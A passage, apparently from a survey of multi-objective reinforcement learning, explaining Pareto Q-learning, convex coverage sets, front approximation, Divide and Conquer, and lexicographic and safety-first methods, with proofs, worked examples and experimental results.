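To act on what it has learned, the agent needs a target vector, because choosing any undominated action in each state can produce a dominated policy, as happens when it picks $(2,2)$ in both rooms. Van Moffaert and Nowé illustrate their solution with a start state whose only action gives reward $(0.2,0)$ and leads to a second state. There, three actions give rewards $(0.9,0.5)$, $(2.0,0.4)$ and $(0,0.6)$, and the episode ends. Without discounting, the vectors available at the start are $(1.1,0.5)$, $(2.2,0.4)$ and $(0.2,0.6)$. If the user chooses $(2.2,0.4)$,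 the agent takes the first action and subtracts its reward, leaving $(2.0,0.4)$, which identifies the next action. With discounting, the agent also divides the remainder by $\gamma$.

When estimates are still inexact or transitions are random, Van Moffaert and Nowé have the agent choose the action whose vector is closest to the target, measured by the sum of the absolute differences across objectives. With random transitions, the agent also needs to know which vector from each next state was used to compute the target. Suppose it entered the left room knowing only that its average target was $(5,5)$. The vector $(2,2)$ is at distance 6 and $(10,0)$ is at distance 10, so the agent would mistakenly choose $(2,2)$, and it would make the same mistake in the right room.

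They tested three rules for choosing actions during learning. The first favours actions whose sets have a large hypervolume, the second favours actions with many undominated vectors, and the third chooses at random among actions with at least one undominated vector.

The first test was a grid in which the agent moves as intended 95% of the time and the Pareto front is a straight line. All three rules came close to the full front, but the random rule came closest. The other two kept favouring some undominated actions over others, so the agent stopped updating parts of the front. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with water pressure as a third objective, all three rules recovered the front and performed almost identically.

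In the original Deep Sea Treasure, a weighted-sum learner again found only the two extreme policies. A learner using Chebyshev functions reached a hypervolume of 957 out of 1,155. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first but overtook both, and it found all ten policies with the random rule.

These are small problems with short fronts. The algorithm stores a set for every state and action in a table, and it is designed for episodes that end. In a continuing problem with a high discount factor, the agent can choose a different action each time it returns to a state, so the sets grow very quickly, as they do in White's algorithm. Van Moffaert and Nowé suggest requiring the same action at every visit, as Wiering and de Jong did in 2007 for deterministic transitions, but this excludes policies that alternate between actions in a state. They argue that the algorithm converges because White's does,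 but they give no formal proof.

### Randomisation makes the Pareto set unnecessary

If the agent may use mixture policies, a convex coverage set is enough to attain the whole Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues credit this result to Vamplew and colleagues (2009).

To prove it, let $\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_n$ be the value vectors of a finite convex coverage set. Let $K$ be the set of all their weighted averages, which are the values of mixtures. Take the value vector $\mathbf{v}$ of any policy and suppose that no vector in $K$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective.

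Let $D$ contain the vectors in $K$ and every vector obtained from them by lowering some components. By assumption, $\mathbf{v}$ is not in $D$. Since $D$ is closed and convex, there are weights $\mathbf{w}$, not all zero, with $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} > \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ for every $\mathbf{x}$ in $D$. None of these weights can be negative, because if $w_i$ were negative, lowering the $i$th component of $\mathbf{x}$ far enough would make $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ exceed $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}$.

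So $\mathbf{w}$ is a non-negative weight vector under which $\mathbf{v}$ has a higher weighted sum than every $\mathbf{v}_i$. This is a contradiction, because a convex coverage set contains a best policy for every such weight vector. Some mixture is therefore at least as good as $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective. If $\mathbf{v}$ is on the front, the mixture cannot dominate it, so the two are equal.

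A mixture never needs more policies than there are objectives, because the front lies on the boundary of $K$. However, the agent must choose which policies to mix, because some mixtures are dominated. In the guinea pig maze, an equal mixture of locations 1 and 2 gives $(0.5,0.5)$, which location 3 dominates. Roijers and colleagues note that the policies in a mixture must be neighbours on the front.

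They conclude that a Pareto coverage set is needed only when the user wants several policies to choose from, the utility function may be non-linear, and the policies must be deterministic. They describe this as surprising because researchers so often treat the Pareto front as the solution to a multi-objective problem. A convex coverage set suffices if the utility function is linear or the agent may randomise. If the user wants a single deterministic policy for a known non-linear function, the agent needs only that policy, which may have to change over time. All of this assumes that the user cares about the average return, not about each run separately.

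### When Pareto and weighted optimality coincide

The theorem also reconciles the claim that weighted sums miss much of the Pareto front with the claim, which goes back to work on occupancy measures, that Pareto optimality and weighted optimality are nearly the same. Lu and colleagues prove a version of the second claim for stationary stochastic policies. Any policy that is optimal for strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal, and any Pareto optimal policy is optimal for some non-negative weights. The first result requires strictly positive weights because a weight of zero can make a dominated policy tie with the one that dominates it.

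Weighted sums miss undominated policies only when policies must be deterministic. The submarine policy that collects 50 in 14 moves is undominated among deterministic policies, but a mixture of policies dominates it. With randomisation allowed, it is no longer on the front, and every policy that remains maximises some weighted sum.

In Lu and colleagues' two-state process, whether a policy is undominated among deterministic stationary policies can depend on the start state. Always taking the second action is worth $(10,2.5)$ from $s_0$, and none of the other three deterministic stationary policies dominates it there. From $s_1$ it is worth $(10,3.5)$, and always taking the first action dominates it with $(15.5,4)$. With randomisation, the policy is dominated from both states. From $s_0$, always taking the first action is worth $(6.5,8)$, and taking the second action in $s_0$ and the first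 in $s_1$ is worth $(12.5,2)$. A mixture of these two policies is worth $(10,4.5)$, which dominates $(10,2.5)$. Lu and colleagues prove that when every state can reach every other, the same stochastic policies are Pareto optimal from every start state.

Even when the two kinds of optimality coincide, an algorithm that maximises weighted sums may find only the corners of the front. Measured from $s_0$, this front has corners at $(4,8.5)$, $(6.5,8)$ and $(12.5,2)$. Points between the first two corners are optimal only when the first objective has weight $\tfrac16$, and points between the last two only when it has weight $\tfrac12$. A learner that draws weights at random will almost never draw either weight, and even if it does, every point on the corresponding edge ties, including the corners.

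To fix this, Lu and colleagues add the same bonus to every objective: a constant $\alpha$ times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, which measures how random its choice is. The bonus makes the front curve smoothly, so each weight vector has a single optimum that moves gradually as the weights change.

In the one-state example with $\alpha=0.2$, equal weights give a policy whose value is about $(14.8,14.8)$, not counting the bonus. Raising the first weight from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the value to about $(17.0,12.7)$, whereas without the bonus it would jump to $(30,0)$. The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes $a_3$, which puts its value slightly inside the triangle.

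Their algorithm, CAPQL, had the highest average weighted return on all four simulated robots they tried, and its results varied less between training runs than those of a comparable method. On the one-legged hopper, a larger $\alpha$ made training faster and more stable, but final performance fell at $\alpha = 0.8$. The method doesn't suit users who need deterministic policies, because it works by rewarding randomness.

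### The size of the front

For deterministic policies, Mandow and colleagues show that the front is guaranteed to stay manageable only under restrictive conditions. If transitions are deterministic, rewards are integers within a range of width $m$, episodes last at most $n$ steps, and there is no discounting, the front for $d$ objectives contains at most $(mn+1)^{d-1}$ vectors. This bound holds because each combination of the first $d-1$ components can appear only once, with the highest possible last component.

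If an episode has 20 steps and the agent chooses a reward of $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ at each one, there are more than a million policies but, without discounting, only 21 different value vectors. With a discount factor of one half, every policy has its own vector and none dominates another. Dropping any of the other conditions can also make the front grow exponentially. If episodes have no maximum length, the front can be infinite.

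The exact Pareto front grew with the width of the grid in a version of Deep Sea Treasure where the submarine can move only right or down and each action has a 20% chance of producing the other move. The front had 6 vectors with three columns, 56 with four, 3,542 with five and 34,243 with six. Computing it for wider grids exceeded the 96-hour limit.

One remedy is to replace the front with an $\varepsilon$-approximate one, an approach by Chatterjee and colleagues (2006) that Roijers and colleagues describe. For every policy, the approximate front contains a policy that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. In the one-state example, the exact front has infinitely many points, but 15 evenly spaced points along the edge are enough for $\varepsilon=1$. Chatterjee and colleagues compute such fronts by linear programming, using stationary stochastic policies.

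Mandow and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and round every vector to a fixed precision during White's backup, so nearly identical vectors merge. With a precision of 0.02, the six-column grid needed 143 vectors instead of 34,243, and the hypervolume was unchanged to one decimal place. The full ten-column grid needed 491 vectors. Coarser rounding can overstate what is attainable: with a precision of 0.1, the hypervolume for six columns was 253.0, slightly above the true value of 252.6.

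The method is still slow when the agent can return to earlier states. On a five-by-five grid with random moves in four directions, it could finish within 12 hours only by rounding to whole numbers.

### Splitting the search into single-objective problems

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) avoids backing up sets. Like optimistic linear support, its algorithm calls a single-objective solver repeatedly and tracks how much it might still be missing. But it searches regions of value space instead of weights, so it can find policies that are not optimal for any weights.

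The solver receives a reference point and looks for an undominated policy whose value vector exceeds it on every objective. If it finds one, the algorithm can rule out the vectors below the new value vector, which are dominated, and the vectors that exceed it on every objective, which no policy can achieve. If the solver fails, no policy exceeds the reference point on every objective, except possibly by less than the chosen tolerance.

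Deep Sea Treasure illustrates the first step. Write each value as minus the number of moves, followed by the treasure:

1. Optimising each objective alone finds $(-1,1)$ and $(-19,124)$. Any other undominated vector lies in the rectangle between $(-19,1)$ and $(-1,124)$.
2. The solver takes $(-19,1)$ as its reference point. It scales each objective by its range, 18 moves and 123 units of treasure, and maximises the smaller of the two scaled gains. The winner is $(-14,50)$, which no weighted sum selects.
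3. This leaves two smaller rectangles, one between $(-19,50)$ and $(-14,124)$ and the other between $(-14,1)$ and $(-1,50)$. The algorithm searches each in the same way.

The best corner of each remaining rectangle gives an upper limit on what the algorithm could still find there. The error is therefore at most the greatest distance from any such corner to its nearest known vector. If distance is the largest difference on any one objective, this bound falls from 18 to 13 in the example after the solver's first success.

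Röpke and colleagues prove that the bound never increases and that the algorithm reaches any positive tolerance in finitely many steps. If $k_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by the tolerance, rounded up, the number of steps is at most

$$\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j-1).$$

With a range of 30 and a tolerance of 1, that is 59 steps for two objectives but 2,611 for three.

The guarantee depends on the solver. One valid solver maximises the sum of the objectives while requiring each objective to be at least its reference value plus the tolerance. Any policy it returns is undominated, because a policy that dominated it would meet the same requirements and have a larger sum. Linear programming solves this problem in polynomial time for randomised policies in a known finite MDP, but the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory.

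In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues therefore used three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, PPO, A2C and DQN, as approximate solvers. They added the rewards collected so far to the agent's input as memory. These solvers can fail to find a policy that exists, in which case the proof no longer applies. If a later result reveals such a mistake, the algorithm corrects it and reuses the remaining results.

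The competitors included two methods designed for weighted sums, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning. A third, Pareto Conditioned Networks, is designed for deterministic environments. Besides Deep Sea Treasure, the tests included a mining cart with random transitions and three objectives, and a robot arm with four. The table gives the average error over five runs, meaning the largest distance from any vector on the front to the nearest one found:

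| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Mining cart | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röpke and colleagues, with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| Röpke and colleagues, with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| Röpke and colleagues, with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The methods for weighted sums did best on the mining cart, whose front is convex, as they assume, and badly on Deep Sea Treasure, whose front isn't. The new method was competitive on all three problems with PPO or A2C, but weak on the two larger ones with DQN. The DQN version chooses actions using the rewards collected in the current run, although the goal depends on their average over runs.

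Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by pooling the results of all the methods, so policies that every method missed don't add to the errors. Their method also tended to need more experience than the other methods, because it learns one policy at a time.

### Using partly known weights

A user who can't give exact weights may still be able to constrain them. These constraints replace the Pareto cone with a wider one, so more pairs of value vectors are comparable and fewer vectors remain undominated.

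In the guinea pig maze, all four locations are undominated if nothing is known about the animal's tastes. If the weight on hay is known to be between one third and two thirds, location 3 dominates location 4, because the two tie at two thirds and location 3 is better everywhere else in the range. If the weight is known to be between 0.4 and 0.6, location 3 also dominates locations 1 and 2, so only its vector remains in the undominated set.

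The same algorithms work with the wider cone after a change of coordinates. Let $\mathbf{w}^1,\dots,\mathbf{w}^m$ be the extreme weight vectors that the user allows. Replacing each reward $\mathbf{r}$ by

$$(\mathbf{w}^1\cdot\mathbf{r},\ \dots,\ \mathbf{w}^m\cdot\mathbf{r})$$

turns the wider order into the ordinary Pareto order on the new vectors. This works because weighted sums pass through both the discounted sum and the expectation.

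In the one-state example, suppose both weights are between one third and two thirds. The rewards $(3,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,1)$ become $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$, so White's algorithm deletes $a_3$ in the first round. Without these bounds, it deletes $a_3$ in the second round, when alternating between the other two actions beats it. Even with the bounds, the front is still infinite, because the weights may be equal, and then every point on the edge from $(30,0)$ to $(0,30)$ ties. If the user instead knows that the first objective's weight is between 0.6 and 0.8, $(30,0)$ beats every other point and the front shrinks to that vector.

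## Lexicographic order: objectives in strict priority

Bounds on the weights can shrink the Pareto front, but a large enough gain on one objective can usually still make up for a loss on another. Some users rule this out. For example, they may want a robot never to accept a greater risk of injuring someone in return for faster work, however small the extra risk. The lexicographic order expresses such a priority by comparing value vectors on the first objective and using the next one only to break ties.

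The order is total, so the agent needs only one vector per state. However, the lower objectives matter only when the higher ones tie exactly, and the estimates of an agent that learns from experience rarely do. This causes most of the difficulties with lexicographic algorithms.

### The order in the one-state example

A vector $\mathbf{u}$ is lexicographically better than $\mathbf{v}$ if, for some $k$,

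$$u_1=v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1}=v_{k-1}\quad\text{and}\quad u_k>v_k.$$

In the one-state example, if the first objective has priority, the best point in the triangle is $(30,0)$, and the agent always takes $a_1$. If the second has priority, the best point is $(0,30)$. Neither ordering selects a compromise such as $(15,15)$. The lower-priority objective has no influence in either case, because only one point in the triangle maximizes the higher-priority one.

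Suppose a fourth action gives a reward of $(2.99, 100)$. Always taking it yields the value vector $(29.9, 1000)$, which still ranks below $(30,0)$. If the reward is $(3,1)$ instead, the action equals $a_1$ on the first objective and is better on the second, so the best value vector becomes $(30,10)$.

A lexicographic optimum is always on the Pareto front, since any vector that dominated it would also be lexicographically better.

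### A general Bellman equation

*Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) studies reinforcement learning under a fixed total order on vectors. Its main example is a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food. If the donkey goes to one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. The donkey should eat enough to survive and, subject to that, lose as few plates as possible. The paper caps the first objective at the amount of food needed for survival, so that many policies tie on it and the second objective can decide among them.

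Their abstract model has five parts: the states, the actions, the actions available in each state, an ordered space of returns, and an operator $H$ that turns the values of states into values of actions. For a discounted MOMDP, $H$ performs the ordinary Bellman backup for each action. Other choices of $H$ describe other goals, such as maximising the worst possible outcome. Let $B$ be the backup that gives each state the best of its action values under the order. For finitely many states and actions, the main theorem assumes that:

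- the returns form a complete normed vector space, and every bounded set of returns has a least upper bound in the order;
- the limit of a convergent increasing sequence of returns is never worse than the first member of the sequence;
- $H$ is continuous and monotone, and brings any two sets of state values closer together by at least a constant factor;
- $B$ has a unique fixed point $\mathbf{v}^+$, and repeated backups converge to it from any bounded starting values.

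The theorem states that $\mathbf{v}^+$ is the best value that stationary policies can attain from each state. A policy that always takes a best action according to $\mathbf{v}^+$ is optimal. Policy improvement also works, meaning that if a new policy's actions are at least as good as the old policy's according to the old policy's values, the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

The proof starts from the value $\mathbf{v}^\pi$ of any policy $\pi$. One backup cannot make this value worse, because $B$ uses the best action in each state and $\pi$ may not. By monotonicity, further backups give an increasing sequence. The sequence converges to $\mathbf{v}^+$, so $\mathbf{v}^+$ is at least as good as $\mathbf{v}^\pi$. A policy that takes the best action in each state according to $\mathbf{v}^+$ has $\mathbf{v}^+$ as its own value, since the policy's Bellman equation has only one solution.

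### Why the usual convergence proof fails

With a single reward, value iteration converges because the backup is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most $\delta$, their backups differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the largest change in any one of them.

The lexicographic maximum does not have this property. The maximum of $(1,0)$ and $(0.99,100)$ is $(1,0)$, but if the 0.99 rises to 1.01, the maximum becomes $(1.01,100)$. A change of 0.02 in the first component of one vector thus moves the second component of the maximum from 0 to 100. If the first components start closer together, a smaller change causes the same jump, so the jump can be arbitrarily large relative to the change. Gábor and colleagues therefore conclude that the contraction argument fails in every norm.

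The order also violates continuity. Every vector $(-1/n,\,1)$ is worse than $(0,0)$, but their limit $(0,1)$ is better. The sequence has no least upper bound among pairs of real numbers, since $(0,b)$ is an upper bound for every $b$, however low. Gábor and colleagues deal with this by allowing infinite components.

The theorem's condition on increasing sequences still holds because it compares the limit only with the sequence's first member. If the first component ever rises, the limit is better than the first member on that component. If the first component stays constant, the same reasoning applies to the second.

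### Solving one objective at a time

Because the backup is not a contraction, Gábor and colleagues analyse it one component at a time. The first component of a state's new value depends only on the first components of the old values, so it follows ordinary value iteration and converges. They argue that, because there are finitely many actions, the set of actions that are best on the first objective eventually stops changing. From then on, the second component follows ordinary value iteration restricted to those actions, and the same reasoning applies to each later component.

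This argument shows that the fixed point is unique, but repeated backups don't always converge to it. The set of best actions can settle on the wrong set, as a small example shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in state $s$ has two actions:

- Action $a$ pays $(0,1)$ and leads to a state that pays $(1,0)$ at every step for ever.
- Action $b$ pays nothing and leads to a state that pays $(10,0)$ once, after which the process ends.

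Both actions are worth 9 on the first objective, and $a$ is better on the second, so the optimal value is $(9,1)$. Starting from zero, value iteration estimates the endless stream of rewards that follows $a$ at $10(1-0.9^n)$ after $n$ rounds, which is always below 10. Its estimate of the single payment that follows $b$ is exact after one round. From the second round on, $b$ looks strictly better on the first objective, so the estimate for $s$ stays at $(9,0)$ forever.

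The remedy is to solve the first objective exactly, for example by policy iteration. The agent then keeps only the actions that are best on the first objective and solves the smaller remaining problem for the second.

### Lexicographic Q-learning

Gábor and colleagues apply the same restriction to Q-learning. Let $A_1(s)$ contain all the actions in state $s$, and let

$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Bigl\{a\in A_i(s)\ :\ Q_i(s,a)=\max_{b\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,b)\Bigr\}.$$

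The set $A_i(s)$ contains the actions that are still tied for best after the agent has considered every objective with higher priority than $i$. Lexicographic Q-learning updates each objective by

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl(r_i+\gamma\max_{a'\in A_i(s')}Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\Bigr).$$

The maximum for each objective must be taken only over the actions that are optimal for the higher-priority objectives. Suppose that an agent must choose between two doors, with no discounting. Behind the left door it can collect either $(4,0)$ or $(0,10)$, and behind the right door it can only collect $(4,3)$. The doors tie on the first objective. The left door has a value of 0 on the second objective, because $(0,10)$ is not among the best options on the first, so the agent goes right and collects $(4,3)$. If each maximum were taken over all actions, the left door would have a value of 10 on the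 second objective and the right door 3. The agent would then go left and take $(4,0)$, because the first objective has priority.

The restriction is not enough for worst-case problems. An existing algorithm, Q-hat, starts with optimistic estimates and only lowers them. With two objectives, early errors in the estimates for the first can temporarily exclude the right action. The estimate for the second objective may then fall below its true value, and the algorithm cannot raise it. Gábor and colleagues instead recommend adaptive real-time dynamic programming, in which the agent builds a model of the process and performs backups on the model as it acts.

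They tested this method on tic-tac-toe. The first objective was the result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the second was to finish quickly. One agent learned with both objectives and another with a single objective. Each trained against five opponents, which ranged from an optimal player to one that moved at random. Gábor and colleagues then searched all the games that could arise and calculated the share that the agent did not lose:

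| Randomness of training opponent | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objective | 73% | 74% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| Two objectives | 85% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

The agent with two objectives also won faster. After training against the four opponents that made random moves, it needed about 3.3 steps to win, compared with about 4.2 for the other agent.

Surprisingly, adding a lower-priority objective improved results on the higher one. Gábor and colleagues traced the gain to exploration. Both agents always took the action that looked best. Estimates of game length started at zero, so among actions with equal results, untried ones looked quicker and the two-objective agent tried them. When the single-objective agent used standard exploration methods, it did about as well as the two-objective agent. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm works on a small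 game, but not that a second objective is useful in itself.

### Ties up to a tolerance

In tic-tac-toe, the worst-case value of a position becomes exact after finitely many backups, so exact ties can occur. In most learning problems they do not. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat estimates as tied when they differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau > 0$. At each step, their value-based algorithm does the following:

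1. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it takes a random action and goes to step 4.
2. Otherwise, it starts with all the actions. For each objective in order of priority, it finds the highest estimate among the remaining actions and drops every action more than $\tau$ below it.
3. It picks one of the remaining actions at random.
4. It updates the estimates for all objectives. For objective $i$, the maximum covers only the actions that survive the filters for higher-priority objectives.

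The algorithm of Gábor and colleagues is the case $\tau=0$. A small positive tolerance solves the problem in the earlier example with actions $a$ and $b$. Once the estimates on the first objective differ by less than $\tau$, the agent keeps both actions and chooses $a$ because its second reward is higher. Each objective can also have its own discount factor, which an ordinary weighted reward doesn't allow.

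Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems with bounded rewards. Every discount factor must be below 1, or else every policy must eventually end the episode. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. Finally, if $q_i(s,a)$ is the true value of an action on objective $i$ under lexicographically optimal behaviour, the tolerance must satisfy

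$$0<\tau<\min_{i,\,s,\,a\ne a'}\bigl|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a')\bigr|.$$

Taken literally, this last condition excludes every problem in which the lower objectives matter. If two actions tie on any objective in any state, the minimum is zero, so no positive tolerance is small enough. If no actions tie, the first objective alone determines the best action in every state.

The condition makes sense if the minimum covers only pairs of actions whose values differ. The proof then works because, as the estimates converge, tied actions come within $\tau$ of each other and stay in the set, while worse actions end up more than $\tau$ below the best and drop out. Skalse and colleagues probably meant this, since they discuss exact ties in their supplement.

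A user usually can't know the smallest gap in advance. For an arbitrary tolerance, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result: in the limit, the policy falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the first two objectives. Suppose the one-state example has an extra action with reward $(2.95, 5)$, and that $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$. Taking this action once lowers the first value by only 0.05, which is within the tolerance, so the agent keeps the action and prefers it for its second reward. But the agent takes it at every step, which reduces the first value from 30 to 29.5, a loss of 0.5 when the bound allows up to 1.

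No such bound holds for the third objective or those below it. The tolerance may admit an action that a strict comparison would exclude. If that action is best on the second objective, its value on the third can be arbitrarily bad.

Shrinking the tolerance to zero doesn't automatically fix this. If it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, tied actions can look different forever, as they do with no tolerance. Skalse and colleagues expect a slow enough decrease to work in practice but don't prove it. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, they varied the tolerance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and performance changed only gradually.

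### Policy gradients with priorities

Filtering requires the agent to compare all its actions, which is impractical when actions are continuous, such as the forces applied by a robot's motors. Skalse and colleagues therefore also adapt policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. Suppose that the policy has reached the levels $k_1,\dots,k_{i-1}$ on the higher-priority objectives. For objective $i$, the problem is to

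$$\text{maximise } K_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_j(\theta)\ge k_j-\tau\ \text{ for every } j<i,$$

where $K_j(\theta)$ is the quantity that the underlying algorithm maximises for objective $j$.

Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_j$, which rises while objective $j$ is below its required level and otherwise falls towards zero. The parameters move in the direction $\nabla K_i+\sum_{j<i}\lambda_j\nabla K_j$, a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients whose weights change during learning. Solving these problems one after another would be slow, so the algorithm works on all of them at once, with much smaller learning rates for lower priorities. By the time a lower-priority objective has a noticeable effect, the higher ones have nearly settled.

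Skalse and colleagues prove that this method inherits the guarantees of the single-objective algorithm it is based on. With A2C it converges to a local lexicographic optimum, and with PPO it converges to an approximate global one under strong assumptions, including very wide neural networks.

The proof assumes, without enough support, that if every stationary point of each objective is optimal, the same is true of their weighted sums. This is false for functions in general, but the step can be justified when the objectives are expected returns with a common discount factor. Their weighted sum is then the expected return for the weighted sum of their rewards, so the single-objective guarantee applies to it.

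*LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises this method and a later one for requiring tolerances suited to the scale of each reward, because setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. It proposes replacing the tolerances with a series of projections that adjust the gradient to respect the higher priorities.

### Experiments on safety and performance

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time depends on the number of objectives. For each setting, they generated 30 random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions. Learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives.

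They then gave agents a cost to minimise first and a reward to maximise second. They compared three lexicographic algorithms, based on DQN, A2C and PPO, with three algorithms for constrained problems called RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC. The constrained algorithms need a limit on the cost, whereas the lexicographic ones simply minimise it. Each algorithm had ten runs on each of three tasks:

- **Cart and pole.** The agent earned more reward the higher the pole was, and paid a cost for leaving a safe region. RCPO had to keep the expected cost at or below 10. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, lexicographic DQN earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary DQN. The other two lexicographic algorithms reduced the cost further and earned less.
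- **Grid.** The agent had to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares, and 10% of the time it moved in a random direction. Lexicographic DQN was the safest but earned nothing, because it mostly stayed near the start. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO earned the most, and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.
- **Road junction.** A car earned 10 for crossing dense traffic and paid a cost of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as an agent that acted at random, but they all learned to earn more reward.

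Lexicographic DQN's lack of reward on the grid may be correct if reducing risk has strict priority over reward, since the agent should then stay near the start whenever doing so reduces its risk at all. Skalse and colleagues count the lack of reward as a failure.

The paper describes the junction result as failing gracefully, because the agents made progress on the second objective when the first was too difficult. This is less reassuring when the first objective is safety. The agents learned to cross the junction without learning to avoid collisions, even though safety was ranked first.

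### Safety first

Shakerinava and colleagues derive lexicographic rewards from assumptions about preferences, using Hausner's version of expected utility theory, which drops continuity. They consider rankings of lotteries over sequences of events. Their memorylessness axiom requires that putting the same event in front of two lotteries either preserves their ranking or, if the event is terminal, makes all lotteries tie. For rankings that are complete, transitive and independent, the axiom holds exactly when utility has the recursive form

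$$\mathbf{u}(e\cdot\tau)=\mathbf{r}(e)+\Gamma(e)\,\mathbf{u}(\tau),$$

where the event $e$ comes first and the sequence $\tau$ follows. The matrix $\Gamma(e)$ replaces the discount factor. It is zero for terminal events, and otherwise it has positive diagonal entries and zeros above the diagonal. With two objectives,

$$u_1(e\cdot\tau)=r_1+\Gamma_{11}u_1(\tau),\qquad u_2(e\cdot\tau)=r_2+\Gamma_{21}u_1(\tau)+\Gamma_{22}u_2(\tau).$$

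Adding a multiple of $u_1$ to $u_2$ never changes a lexicographic ranking, because the second component matters only when the first components are equal, and in that case both second components change by the same amount. Adding a multiple of $u_2$ to $u_1$ can change the ranking.

One case has a simple interpretation. Let $o^\dagger$ be a catastrophe. The "safety first" axiom states that for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any $\varepsilon>0$,

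$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\ \prec\ q.$$

Any lottery with even a tiny chance of catastrophe is therefore worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among safe lotteries satisfy the usual four axioms, utility needs only two components. A safe outcome with ordinary utility $u'$ has utility $(0,u')$, and the catastrophe has $(-1,0)$, so the first component of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of catastrophe.

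For a sequence that begins with a non-terminal event $e$, this becomes

$$\mathbf{u}(e\cdot\tau)=\bigl(u_1(\tau),\ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\bigr).$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future is safe. It multiplies the event's reward because rewards collected before a catastrophe don't count. Suppose that an event gives a reward of 5, and that what follows gives 20 with probability 0.9 and is otherwise a catastrophe. The future has value $(-0.1,18)$. Without discounting, the whole sequence has value $(-0.1,\ 0.9\cdot5+18)=(-0.1,22.5)$. The second component is 90% of the safe total of 25.

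Shakerinava and colleagues also solve one objective at a time to prove that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every state. They first keep only the actions that are best for the first objective. The remaining policies all have the same value on that objective, so the term $\Gamma_{21}u_1$ no longer depends on the agent's later choices. They can then treat this term as part of the second reward, which leaves an ordinary MDP.

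The theorem doesn't directly cover the safety-first model that motivates it. The proof assumes that every diagonal entry of $\Gamma$ is below 1, but in that model the entry for safety is 1, because delay does not make a catastrophe less bad.

Without discounting, choosing a best action at every step can fail. Suppose the first objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the agent can either go there or wait. Waiting also has value 1, because the agent can still go later. An agent that always waits therefore takes a best action at every step but never reaches the goal.

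Avoiding a catastrophe does not have this problem. Let $p(s)$ be the lowest attainable probability of catastrophe from state $s$, with $p=1$ once a catastrophe has happened. Suppose the agent always takes actions that keep the expected value of $p$ unchanged. After any number of steps, that expected value is still $p(s)$, so the probability that a catastrophe has already happened is at most $p(s)$. Every such policy is therefore as safe as possible. The agent can then optimise the second objective over these actions, and the theorem's conclusion holds as long as that objective is discounted.

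Waiting forever is also a problem when the first objective is to minimise the highest single-step cost of a journey. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*. They first minimise the expected value of that highest cost, then the total of a second cost.

The usual Bellman equation fails here because the best action depends on past costs. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure cost of 6 and an equal chance of 0 or 10. If it has incurred no cost so far, the gamble gives an expected maximum of 5, which is better than 6. If it has already incurred a cost of 8, the gamble gives an expected maximum of 9, which is worse than the 8 from the sure cost. The state therefore has to include the highest cost so far.

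Once an agent has taken a step with a cost of 8, any further step with a cost of 8 or less leaves the maximum unchanged, so the agent may loop to avoid a higher-cost step towards the goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by setting a time limit and a large penalty for missing it. In their grid example, the limit is 200 steps and the penalty is one million. Most steps have a cost of 20, and the agent has to pass through one of two gateways, which have costs of 30 and 90. It chooses the one with a cost of 30.

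### Priorities that depend on the situation

A single order of priorities may not suit every part of a task. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should put travel time first on a motorway, pedestrian safety first in a busy town, and avoiding uneven surfaces first at roadworks. In the paper's model, each state belongs to a context, and each context has its own order of priorities and possibly its own rewards.

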